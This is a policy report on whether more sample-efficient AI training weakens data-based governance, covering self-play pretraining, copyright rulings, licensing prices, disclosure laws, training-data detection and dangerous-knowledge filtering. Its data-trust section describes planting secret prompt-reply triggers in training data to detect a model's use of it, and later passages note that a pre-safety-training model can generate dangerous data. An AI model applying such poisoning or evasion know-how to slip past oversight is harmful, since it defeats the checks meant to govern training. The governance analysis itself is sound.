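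The difficult part was deciding which programs to reward. The researchers rewarded the generator for programs whose output would push the learner's parameters in the direction they had recently been moving. They had first considered rewarding sequences that the learner found hard to predict, but random noise is as hard to predict as anything and teaches nothing. The reward they chose gives little credit for sequences the learner has mastered, which hardly push the parameters at all, or for noise, which pushes them in no consistent direction.

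The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its loss fell predictably as they used more compute, at rates similar to those for models trained on natural data. Learning from random programs was much slower than learning from well-chosen ones. None of 164 million randomly sampled programs produced a Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, but the generator had found one that did by its 512th round of training. For text and code, however, training on sentences from artificial grammars still worked better than self-play.

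These were very small models, with fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used some natural data to choose their settings. A similar rate of improvement also does not mean a similar final result. Cowsik and colleagues suggest splitting the data term of the Chinchilla law into two:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ

D_u stands for patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as copying and nesting, and D_c for information about one particular world. Self-play can increase only D_u, so the loss from missing information about that world remains however long the models train. Cowsik and colleagues accept that "facts about a particular world must ultimately enter through interaction with that world", and do not present their method as a replacement for natural data.

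They hope that it could complement ordinary pretraining, and Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) reports that it could help future systems learn more efficiently from real data. Experiments with simpler abstract data give some reason for doubt. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained models first on nested brackets or on grids of cells that change by a fixed rule, and then on natural language. With the same total compute, this never gave a lower loss on natural text than training on natural text alone, even when only 100 million tokens of it were available and had to be repeated.

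Stern and colleagues also reproduced an earlier result in which the grids reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. The advantage disappeared when they changed the random starting values for training, because the ordinary model improved more. Abstract data helped when training on it used extra compute and the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of human text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. The models also lost what they had learned from the abstract data once training moved on to language. The study did not test data that adapts to the learner, so self-play might do better.

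### The human-quality ceiling

Even where synthetic data works, improving its quality may be harder above the level of the best human work, a level Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. Below that level, better human examples already exist, and a developer only has to find or buy them. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training.

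Above the ceiling, an AI system has nothing better to copy, so it would have to construct examples that surpass anything in its training data, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer and then training on the results. It could also practise on tasks harder than any that people have solved. Forethought thinks both are possible, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but they use a lot of scarce compute. In its illustration, every step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, but each can still be faster than the one before. The effect may also be small, because data in many fields is already close to the ceiling and progress in those fields may not have slowed.

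This argument is strongest where checking is easier than solving. It is weaker for skills such as choosing which research question to pursue, where nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was better than the best expert's. It also poses a problem for people who hope to govern AI through data. Beyond the level of the best human experts, good data would be more expensive to produce, but human experts would no longer supply it. Influence would pass to whoever had the computing power and reliable verifiers.

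### Where models still need human data

In board games, formal mathematics and much of programming, a program can check answers reliably and with little compute, so model-generated solutions can already replace many human ones. A company that sells worked solutions in these fields has little power over a developer with a capable model and enough compute. Outside games, though, developers usually still pretrain the model on human text, and people still write many of the problems and tests.

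For general prose, synthetic text can extend a developer's existing collection, but additional human text is still more useful in controlled comparisons. Human data is hardest to replace in fields like law and management, where experts disagree and results may take years to appear, and for questions that depend on facts about the world. A model cannot work out yesterday's news or a hospital's patient records from what it already knows.

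Experimental science falls between these cases. A laboratory can act as a verifier by testing a model's predictions, for example about how a mutation affects a virus. But each test takes time, equipment and often permission, and produces new real-world data that the laboratory can withhold. An accurate enough simulation could replace some of these tests, but building one would first require real measurements.

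## Licensing, copyright and the price of data

Premise 3 of the erosion argument is that a lever works only because developers need data that others control. The prices developers pay for licences reflect that need, so licensing is a good test of the premise.

### Where an owner's bargaining power comes from

The most a developer will pay for an archive depends on how much value the archive adds, what the best substitute would offer and cost, and what the developer risks by taking the archive without permission.

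Suppose an archive would add $40 million to the value of a model. A developer that has no substitute and cannot take the archive without paying will pay up to $40 million for it. Now suppose that a mixture of public and synthetic text would give 80% of the benefit, or $32 million, for $5 million. The developer would gain $27 million by using the mixture, so it will pay at most $13 million for the archive, because at any higher price it would gain more from the mixture.

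In general, if the archive adds value V, and a substitute costing c gives a share s of that value, the ceiling on the price is

(1 − s) × V + c

The first term is the part of the value that the substitute cannot supply, and the second is the money the developer saves by not paying for the substitute.

| Share of the value the substitute gives | Cost of the substitute | Most the developer will pay |
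|---|---|---|
| No substitute | – | $40 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $25 million |
| 80% | $5 million | $13 million |
| 90% | $5 million | $9 million |
| 95% | $2 million | $4 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1 million |

The owner also has a minimum price. If granting a licence would cost it $5 million in lost subscriptions, it would refuse a deal in the last two rows, but its refusal would cost the developer only $4 million or $1 million.

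The same ceiling applies to an owner who wants a promise instead of money. Suppose a newspaper will license its archive without a fee if the developer agrees not to sell surveillance tools. The developer will accept only if keeping that promise costs it less than the ceiling.

Legal risk also limits what a developer will pay for an archive that it could copy from the public web. If the developer expects a 20% chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit, copying has an expected cost of $10 million, so it will pay no more than that for a licence, even if a substitute costs $13 million. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost of copying is $25 million, but the developer will still pay no more than $13 million because it can use the substitute instead. Stronger copyright law therefore cannot raise the price above the cost of a good substitute. But if courts allow the copying outright, the price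 can fall close to zero even for an archive with no substitute.

### What American courts have decided

Fair use is a defence in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. The amount taken has not decided any of the three main rulings on AI training so far.

Two of those rulings came from federal judges in California in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that Alsup analysed the training separately from the library of pirated copies. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. On that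 reasoning, a developer can buy one copy of a book instead of licensing it, which leaves the author with very little bargaining power.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training on copyrighted works without permission will often be illegal. An author with better evidence might therefore win against a developer that had copied no more than Meta did.

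Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them. The size of the payment depended on the number of books copied, but whether Anthropic was liable did not. At the same rate, a tenth as many pirated books would have cost about $150 million. A more sample-efficient developer could reduce such a payment by pirating fewer books, but it could avoid this kind of claim altogether by buying them.

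The third ruling went against the developer. Ross Intelligence wanted to build an AI search engine for lawyers and asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from another company, whose writers had based many of the memos' questions on headnotes, Westlaw's short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025), the trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos one by one and found that Ross had infringed 2,243.

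Westlaw asks its editors to keep headnotes to 800 characters where possible, so the 2,243 headnotes would come to less than half a million tokens, a tiny quantity of text. Ross argued that it had taken only a small percentage of Westlaw's headnotes. Bibas replied that the percentage was "neither necessary nor sufficient" to settle even the fair-use factor that concerns the amount taken. Ross won on that factor because its users never saw the headnotes, but it lost on purpose and market effect, which weigh more.

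The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, had reported that the judges spent much of the June hearing on whether Ross had built a market substitute for Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), who wrote the opinion, called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case" in which Ross used the headnotes for a very similar purpose, aiming to compete directly. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court calling that use "minimally transformative at best", meaning that it added little new purpose.

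One of Bibas's reasons was that harm to a potential market for AI training data counts against the copier. The two California judges rejected that idea, holding that copyright does not entitle authors to fees for this kind of use. If higher courts side with Bibas, each working licence will strengthen later copyright owners' cases because it is evidence that such a market exists.

The other reason was that Ross did not need to copy, since it could have written its own questions or paid someone to write them without using the headnotes. A good substitute lowers the price an owner can charge, but on this reasoning it also makes unlicensed copying harder to defend. As synthetic data improves, developers may have more trouble persuading a judge that they had no practical alternative to a publisher's archive.

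Ross's product returned passages from existing judgments and generated no new text, so the ruling may not extend to chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this limit, but that copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately. Commentators were already divided over the three trial rulings. IPWatchdog's *Training Data on Trial* (2025) finds that all three follow one principle, that training is not fair use when it reproduces the work's function in the market. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) finds no single direction and notes that the California decisions do not bind other courts. The single principle fits *ROSS* well, but it overstates how settled *Kadrey* is, because Chhabria left the question of market harm open for authors with better evidence.

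The next major decision will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the New York Times and the Authors Guild. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked Stein in September to rule on fair use without a trial, and that in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models learn from works without reproducing them. The publishers say that unlicensed copying has created products that compete with their own. Both arguments are about how the companies used the text, so a developer that trained on a tenth as much text would face much the same dispute. Copyright owners are still filing suits while the ruling is pending, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from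 November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright suits in that month.

### The European opt-out

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has reserved that right. For material published online, owners must make the reservation machine-readable. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of.

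The opt-out applies however much is copied, so a developer needs permission to copy one reserved article just as it would to copy a million. Better sample efficiency therefore does not create a loophole, but it does help developers comply, because those who need less text can more easily leave out every work whose owner has refused.

Greater sample efficiency can make it easier for developers to do without works whose owners have opted out of training. Whether this weakens the opt-out as a lever depends on what the owner wanted. A novelist who wanted to stay out of the training data has succeeded, but a newspaper that opted out in the hope of selling a licence has lost a potential customer. The opt-out also covers only the work, not the facts in it, so a developer can learn the same facts from another newspaper or from the answers of a model trained elsewhere.

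### What developers pay

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) collects 24 major deals from announcements, company filings and press reports. The table lists some of the best documented.

| Seller and buyer | Material | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | News archive and other publisher content | More than $250 million over five years, in cash and credits |
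| Reddit and Google, 2024 | Continuing feed of users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI, 2024 | Magazine archives | At least $16 million a year |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title, half of it for the author |
| Freepik and unnamed AI firms, 2024 | About 200 million stock images | 2 to 4 cents an image |
| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | News, recipes and sports coverage | $20 million to $25 million a year |

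These figures cannot show whether prices have risen or fallen, because no two deals cover the same thing. The New York Times receives less than half as much a year as News Corp, but from a different buyer, for different material, and partly for summaries that Amazon's Alexa assistant reads out to users. Several sellers now charge for continuing access, which is a sensible response to better sample efficiency. A developer needs to buy an archive only once to train on it many times, but that archive won't include later news.

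Developers cannot license all their training text at $5,000 a book. An 80,000-word book has about 107,000 tokens, so that price is nearly 5 cents a token, and 15 trillion tokens would cost about $700 billion. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that work-by-work licensing may not scale because developers of general models want access to a whole corpus. It predicts that premium and specialist datasets will keep a distinct value where buyers care about careful selection, legality, authenticity or recency.

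Better sample efficiency could make a fully licensed model more realistic. If a developer could match today's performance with a tenth of the text, licensing it at HarperCollins's rate would cost $70 billion, or far less if most of the text came at bulk prices. That would still be too expensive for nearly every developer. Even so, a lever that depends on consent doesn't have to weaken when developers need less data, because licensing the data also becomes cheaper.

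Other features of the market favour buyers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point to free public collections such as Common Crawl, which buyers can use instead of commercial data and which therefore hold down its price. Sellers also struggle to prove what their data is worth, because buyers cannot judge a dataset without seeing it, and anyone who has seen it can copy it. News Corp takes part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's services. A publisher that builds products on those services will find it harder to end the deal when the contract comes up for renewal.

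Only 7 of the 24 deals pay the people who created the data. Le Monde's journalists get 25% of its AI revenue, a share they secured through their union. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists an opt-in scheme for authors at Cambridge University Press. In most of the other cases, only the publisher or platform can refuse a deal, if anyone can.

### From archives to experts

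Developers also pay to have new data created. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to write training material for AI developers, had annualised revenue of about $450 million in September 2025. That is roughly three times the combined yearly value of the News Corp, Reddit, Dotdash Meredith and New York Times deals. Mercor usually charges by the hour for experts' time, plus a fee for organising and checking the work.

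Data suppliers hire people for very specific tasks. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes job listings for turning old documents into polished Word files, drafting realistic securities filings or writing template market research. Patel expects the industry's revenue to reach tens of billions of dollars a year. Suppliers also build training environments, simulated workplaces with tasks and a way of scoring the results. A developer with more computing power gets more out of every environment it buys, because its models can train in it for longer.

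This spending suggests that scarcity has moved from bulk text to specialist work, as one would expect if repetition, filtering and synthetic data reduce the need for new ordinary text more than the need for new expert work. But developers may also spend little on text because they can take most of it from the web at a legal risk they consider acceptable. If courts ruled that copying unlawful, spending on text could rise sharply even if text were no scarcer. The comparison also sets Mercor's revenue from all its customers, much of which goes to the experts, against four individual deals.

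The shift does not give experts the same kind of leverage that publishers have. A publisher can refuse to renew a licence, but an expert sells the work outright and cannot withdraw it later. Any one accountant is also easy to replace. In the earlier formula, s is close to 1 for a single expert, and c is the cost of hiring the next one. Experts whose skills few people share have much more leverage, as do professions that bargain collectively.

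### Strikes, blocked crawlers and a public data trust

Individuals have almost no bargaining power over data, because a model performs about as well without any one person's posts. In a data strike, many people withhold their data at once to gain bargaining power, but a strike over ordinary text would have to be enormous to have much effect. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, withholding a random tenth of 15 trillion training tokens would raise the loss by about 0.0025, and withholding half would raise it by about 0.018, or roughly 1% of the total loss.

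Better sample efficiency makes a strike by data owners harder to organise. Suppose ten owners hold interchangeable archives and a developer needs nine of them. Any two owners can cause a shortage by refusing to license their archives. If better methods reduce the number needed to three, eight owners must refuse, and each will be tempted to break the strike for a good price. A strike has a better chance in a narrow field where the strikers hold nearly all the data and continually produce more, as when only a few laboratories measure a particular kind of virus. It does little to stop developers from using text they have already copied.

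A website can withhold its data by blocking crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Most sites use a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers should not copy, but crawler operators can ignore it. A site can also refuse connections from crawlers, but it must first recognise those disguised as ordinary visitors. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that such restrictions have made data "effectively excludable". That seems right for new material on a well-defended site, but too strong for older pages that are already in Common Crawl or on other websites. Blocking works only if the site can detect crawlers or penalise operators who ignore robots.txt, and if it has data that developers cannot find elsewhere.

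In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a national data trust that would manage training data on the public's behalf. It would collect text from the web, hold data from users and paid annotators, and license the whole collection to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money could support artists and others whose work the models draw on. The trust could also impose conditions, such as audits or limits on access to the finished model.

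The trust would have power only if developers used its data and nothing else. Chan and colleagues think a ban on web scraping is infeasible because researchers and archivists also need to scrape. They propose checking the training itself by planting secret pairs of prompts and replies in the trust's dataset. A model trained on the data would give the planted reply when it received the matching prompt. In an earlier experiment, changing 0.01% of a dataset of captioned images was enough to make a model produce a chosen caption.

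Planted replies show that a developer used the trust's data, but they cannot rule out that it used other data too. To check for other data, the trust would need copies of the model saved at intervals during training and a record of the data used between them. The trust would repeat parts of the training and check that it got nearly the same parameters. It would also check that training began from random parameters, since a developer might otherwise start with a model already trained on private data. No version of this method yet has a formal guarantee against cheating, and repeating the training takes a lot of computing power.

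Chan and colleagues suggest another test, in which the trust could use scaling laws to predict how well a model should perform from the amount of data its developer requested. A model that did much better would be suspicious. Sample efficiency would directly undermine this test, because a developer with a data multiplier of five would look exactly like one that had secretly trained on five times as much data. The trust would have to know each developer's methods to tell the difference, and developers keep those secret.

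In 2023, when human text was harder to replace, Chan and colleagues also acknowledged that model-generated data could reduce the trust's bargaining power, and concluded that it might be best to set one up early. The part of their plan that has gained the most importance since then is the suggestion that annotators who provide human feedback, or the platforms that employ them, could place their work in the trust and bargain as a group. Developers now pay so much for expert demonstrations that including them might give a trust more power than another copy of the web would. Most of the specialists in a field, including those in other countries, would need to join, because a developer could otherwise hire the ones who stayed out.

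## Provenance and disclosure rules

Disclosure rules are a hard case for premise 3, which holds that data-based levers work only because developers need data that others control. A publisher loses bargaining power when a developer can do without its archive, but a government can enforce disclosure of training data by denying developers access to its market, whether or not they need anybody's data.

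### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The duty covers every stage from pretraining to post-training and also applies to open-weight models. It took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, while providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

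| Kind of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| All text together | One of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion |
| Free public datasets | Names and links for any that make up more than 3% of the public data of that type, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and its type, such as text or images |
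| Other private datasets from third parties | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider scraped | Its crawlers, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (fewer for small firms) |
| Synthetic data | Whether there is any, its type, and which models generated it |

Providers do not have to reveal the proportions of their training data mix or list individual works, and the AI Office will not check whether a particular work is in the data.

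A separate part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 10 requires their training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases and record where the data came from. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. These duties don't depend on data being scarce. A developer who uses 1,000 records must meet the same standard as one who uses a billion, and may find it harder because a small dataset can easily leave some groups out.

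### What California requires

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available in the state to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists several of them, including the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law applies to datasets of any size and to fine-tuning that materially changes a system. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices.

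Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, but this did not settle whether the law is constitutional (Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*). On appeal, the state argues that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it requires developers to give consumers facts that help them choose between models (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Better sample efficiency could strengthen xAI's trade-secret argument, because a description of a few thousand well-chosen examples might be enough for competitors to make something similar, whereas a general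 description of trillions of tokens of web text gives them little.

### Early evidence of compliance

Few companies published EU summaries until enforcement was close. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report finding four in a January 2026 search, along with a similar document from Microsoft. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had counted 39. The lab's tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, with at least one from each of those six companies, and lists another 46 models that the lab thinks should have a summary. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have also published summaries. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines led companies to publish,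 even though they had little to fear from any single data owner.

The summaries are mostly vague. In August, the AI Accountability Lab gave them an average grade of C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Most acknowledged using Common Crawl but did not identify the version, so website owners could not tell whether their pages were included. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while the one for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, received A and A+. A low grade does not prove a breach, because the graders set their own weights and treated optional fields as compulsory.

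In the first disclosures under California's law, OpenAI and Anthropic similarly kept to broad descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

The AI Office can require more than the public form does. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered copyright as well as security. The office can also demand access to a model and have it taken off the market, according to a Chinese business-news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

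### Do these rules depend on scarcity?

A provider that wants to sell a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data, even if it needs no outside data. Premise 3 is therefore wrong about the legal duty to disclose. But disclosure becomes less useful to an archive's owner when a developer uses synthetic text instead of copying the archive, because the owner then loses the copyright claim it might have had.

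Smaller datasets should make disclosure work better in one respect, because a person can check them. The 400 worked solutions that Kopiczko and colleagues used for fine-tuning came to at most 4 million tokens, or about 3 million words. At 250 words a minute, one auditor could read them all in 200 hours, about five working weeks. Reading 15 trillion tokens at the same speed would take 375,000 years of full-time work.

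But as datasets shrink, the choice of examples matters more, and neither law requires developers to explain it. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that accountability requires disclosing the practices, standards and rationales behind a dataset, which the current mandates leave hidden. In Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 experiment, 1,000 carefully chosen examples worked better than 1,000 random ones from the same collection. A summary that named only the collection would not show that difference. The European Commission left curation details out of its form to protect trade secrets.

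Size thresholds cause a different problem, because the middle band for text is so wide that a developer could cut its training text from 9 trillion tokens to 2 billion and still tick the same box. The 3% rule for public datasets is better designed, since the threshold shrinks with the total, but it still misses small, potent datasets. For a model trained on 6 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 180 billion tokens, so the developer would not have to name a dataset of 4 million tokens, which is 45,000 times smaller.

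Whether a developer must file a summary depends on how much computing power the training used, so a method that saves data can take a model out of scope only if it also saves compute. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a text model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^23. If a better method needed only a tenth of the tokens, the model would fall below the threshold. If the developer instead trained for ten epochs on a tenth of the text, the compute would be the same and the model would still be covered.

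The EU's summary requirement mostly doesn't apply to fine-tuning. Under the same guidelines, a firm that modifies another firm's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B for 128 epochs on 400 examples takes about one twelve-thousandth of that compute. Someone could therefore give an open-weight model a new skill without having to provide a summary, though AB 2013 would probably apply if they offered the result to Californians.

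Developers can also avoid disclosure by not training on the data. The EU form does not cover material that a model looks up or receives in a prompt while in use, unless the model is also trained on it. Gupta and colleagues say rules should consider such material because it affects what a model can do. The gap will widen if models get better at learning from a few examples in a prompt.

### A licensed corpus and a second firm

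Suppose firm A licenses a publisher's corpus and trains a model on it. Firm B then trains its own model from scratch, using only answers from A's model. What B has to disclose under the EU rules depends on how it got the answers.

| How firm B gets the answers | What B must disclose |
|---|---|
| It queries A's model, or pays someone to do so | The name of A's model and a link to its summary, if the model is on the market |
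| It queries a model that A has not put on the market | Information about the model, including a general description of its training data if B knows it and others need it to exercise their rights |
| It downloads a free public collection of answers | The collection's name and a link |
| It buys an existing private collection | The collection's name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |

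In the first case, a reader can follow the link from B's summary to A's but may not learn who published the text, because A only has to state that it licensed some text and does not have to name the publisher. The European Commission reasoned that rightsholders already know which licences they have signed, but this does not help a publisher find out about B. Blankvoort and colleagues noticed the same effect in the summary from Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data and so had relatively little to disclose.

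As written, California's statute requires more of A. The topics a developer must address include the sources or owners of the datasets and whether it bought or licensed them. B must disclose whether it used synthetic data, but explaining why is optional, and no topic expressly requires B to name the model that generated the data. A court might decide that A's model is a "source" of B's dataset, but unless one does, B could try to comply with a disclosure of a sentence or two.

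Neither law extends the publisher's terms to B. A licence that forbids A to build surveillance tools does not bind B. A's terms of use may forbid training on its answers, but normally only A can enforce them. The publisher could sue B for copyright infringement if the answers reproduced its protected wording, but an EU opt-out would not help the publisher, since B never copied its pages.

The publisher's best protection is its contract with A, which could require A to prohibit distillation, watch for it and report what it finds. But A will accept those terms only if it needs the corpus enough, so the publisher's control over B depends on scarcity, although the duty to disclose does not.

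### Detecting training data from outside

If a developer leaves something out of its summary, a data owner may be able to find evidence of it in the model.

One method is to plant a canary string, a random sequence that appears nowhere else. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on a text that contained it. When the second half is ten random digits, the chance of guessing it in one attempt is one in 10 billion, so false alarms are extremely rare. Misses are much more likely, because a model may not memorise a string that appears only once in its training data, and a developer can delete text that looks random.

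Membership tests measure whether a model predicts a passage of ordinary text suspiciously well compared with similar passages it has not seen. Duan and colleagues, in a 2024 study cited by Hausenloy and colleagues, found that in most settings these tests barely beat random guessing on large language models. They explained that these models train on a great deal of text for few passes, and that new text often closely resembles text already in the training data.

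Even a weak test of whether a model was trained on a text can help somebody who owns many texts. Suppose that a test flags 1% of articles a model has never seen and 1.5% of those it trained on. The result for a single article is worthless, but with 10,000 articles the owner should expect about 100 flags if the developer did not use them and 150 if it did, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. With 100 articles, the expected numbers are 1 and 1.5, which are too close to tell apart. These figures are illustrative, and in practice the owner would need comparable articles that the model had definitely not seen to estimate the baseline rate.

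Duan and colleagues' explanation implies that training for many epochs should make detection easier. Repetition lowers a model's loss on its training text more than its loss on new text, and membership tests rely on this difference. If repetition raised the share of training articles flagged from 1.5% to 20%, the owner of 100 articles would expect 20 flags instead of one or two. A developer who gets more out of a small archive by repeating it may therefore leave clearer evidence. However, the best recipes for repeated data use strong weight decay to limit overfitting, which may weaken that evidence. It is unclear which effect is larger.

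None of this helps much against firm B. A's model might memorise the publisher's canary string, but B's model would be exposed to the string only if it appeared in one of A's answers. A is better placed to catch B because it can watermark its answers by adding a hidden statistical pattern that identifies its model, but rewriting the answers can weaken or remove the pattern.

### Controls along the supply chain

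Hausenloy and colleagues propose five mechanisms, most of which do not rely on finding traces in a finished model.

Under one proposal, canary strings would mark dangerous material. Data producers would register the strings with a regulator, which would share them privately with developers, and developers would have to scan their datasets and remove anything marked. This doesn't require a model to memorise anything, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. It also fails if somebody paraphrases the document and drops the string.

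Developers would also have to filter harmful content from their data, using criteria from government safety agencies, and let auditors check the results. Above some threshold, developers and data vendors would report the size, sources, composition and filtering of their datasets to a government auditor. The auditor could see much more than the EU makes public, without revealing anything to competitors. But if the threshold depended on the size or cost of a training run, cheap fine-tuning on a small dataset would fall below it, as it does in the EU.

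The fourth mechanism is better security for datasets and for the programs that generate synthetic data. Greater sample efficiency makes this more important. At about four bytes per token, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes, which is hard to steal unnoticed, while one of 4 million tokens takes up about 16 megabytes and fits in an email attachment.

Finally, vendors would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest applying this to large purchases or to particular types of data. A rule based on the type of data is more likely to last, because a vendor can recognise laboratory measurements of a virus even if a customer wants only a few.

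They would phase these measures in, starting with canaries to measure unauthorised use. Reporting and customer checks would follow, then compulsory filtering and security if necessary.

### When a developer makes its own data

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that covertly generated data could defeat their supply-chain rules. *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data* (Thakur and Hausenloy, 2025) says such rules fail when the same people generate, process and train on the data.

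Hausenloy and colleagues point out that even a regulated developer could generate dangerous synthetic data, using an early version of its own model that hasn't yet had the safety training that makes the released version refuse dangerous requests.

Thakur and Hausenloy reply that synthetic data also offers new points of control. Developers could generate attacks and train models to resist them, add examples of situations that real data underrepresents, and write text that demonstrates chosen values. They argue that developers have commercial reasons to do so, such as more reliable models and fewer scandals. These techniques are useful, but they give control to the developer. A regulator or data owner could not use them to find out what data a developer had generated, or to stop the developer from generating it.

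Their suggestion that developers document how they generate data is more relevant to disclosure. The EU form already requires providers to name the models that wrote their synthetic data, and a fuller record could include the prompts, the source documents and the rules for choosing which outputs to keep. The form exempts the use of models to clean or enrich data, and a developer might claim that exemption for rephrased web pages. It would still have to report the original pages as scraped data, which is what the pages' owners most need to know.

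Checking such a record would be difficult. Generating 4 million tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes only minutes on one modern chip, so a regulator who monitored computing power would not notice it. The AI Office would have to rely on inspecting the developer's files or on people inside the company. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a whistleblower channel. For synthetic data, this may be more useful than any test on the finished model.

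## Dataset curation and the filtering of dangerous knowledge

A developer that removes text about biological weapons from its own training data doesn't depend on anyone else to withhold that text, so premise 3 of the erosion argument seems not to apply. But filtering works only if the resulting gap in the model's knowledge lasts. A model that learns more from less data might learn enough from the few dangerous documents the filter missed, or work out the missing facts from the remaining text. Somebody might also restore the knowledge later by training the model on a little new data, though this mostly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Premise 3 then becomes relevant again, because the gap lasts only while people who want to fill it lack suitable data.

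### How developers build a filter

A developer first needs examples labeled as dangerous or harmless to train a classifier, a program that scores each new document for how dangerous it looks. The developer then picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used a Claude model to generate some by answering ordinary science questions and questions about weapons. The best classifier, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that reflects both missed documents and wrongly flagged ones. Running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so they chose a much smaller model that scored 0.94.

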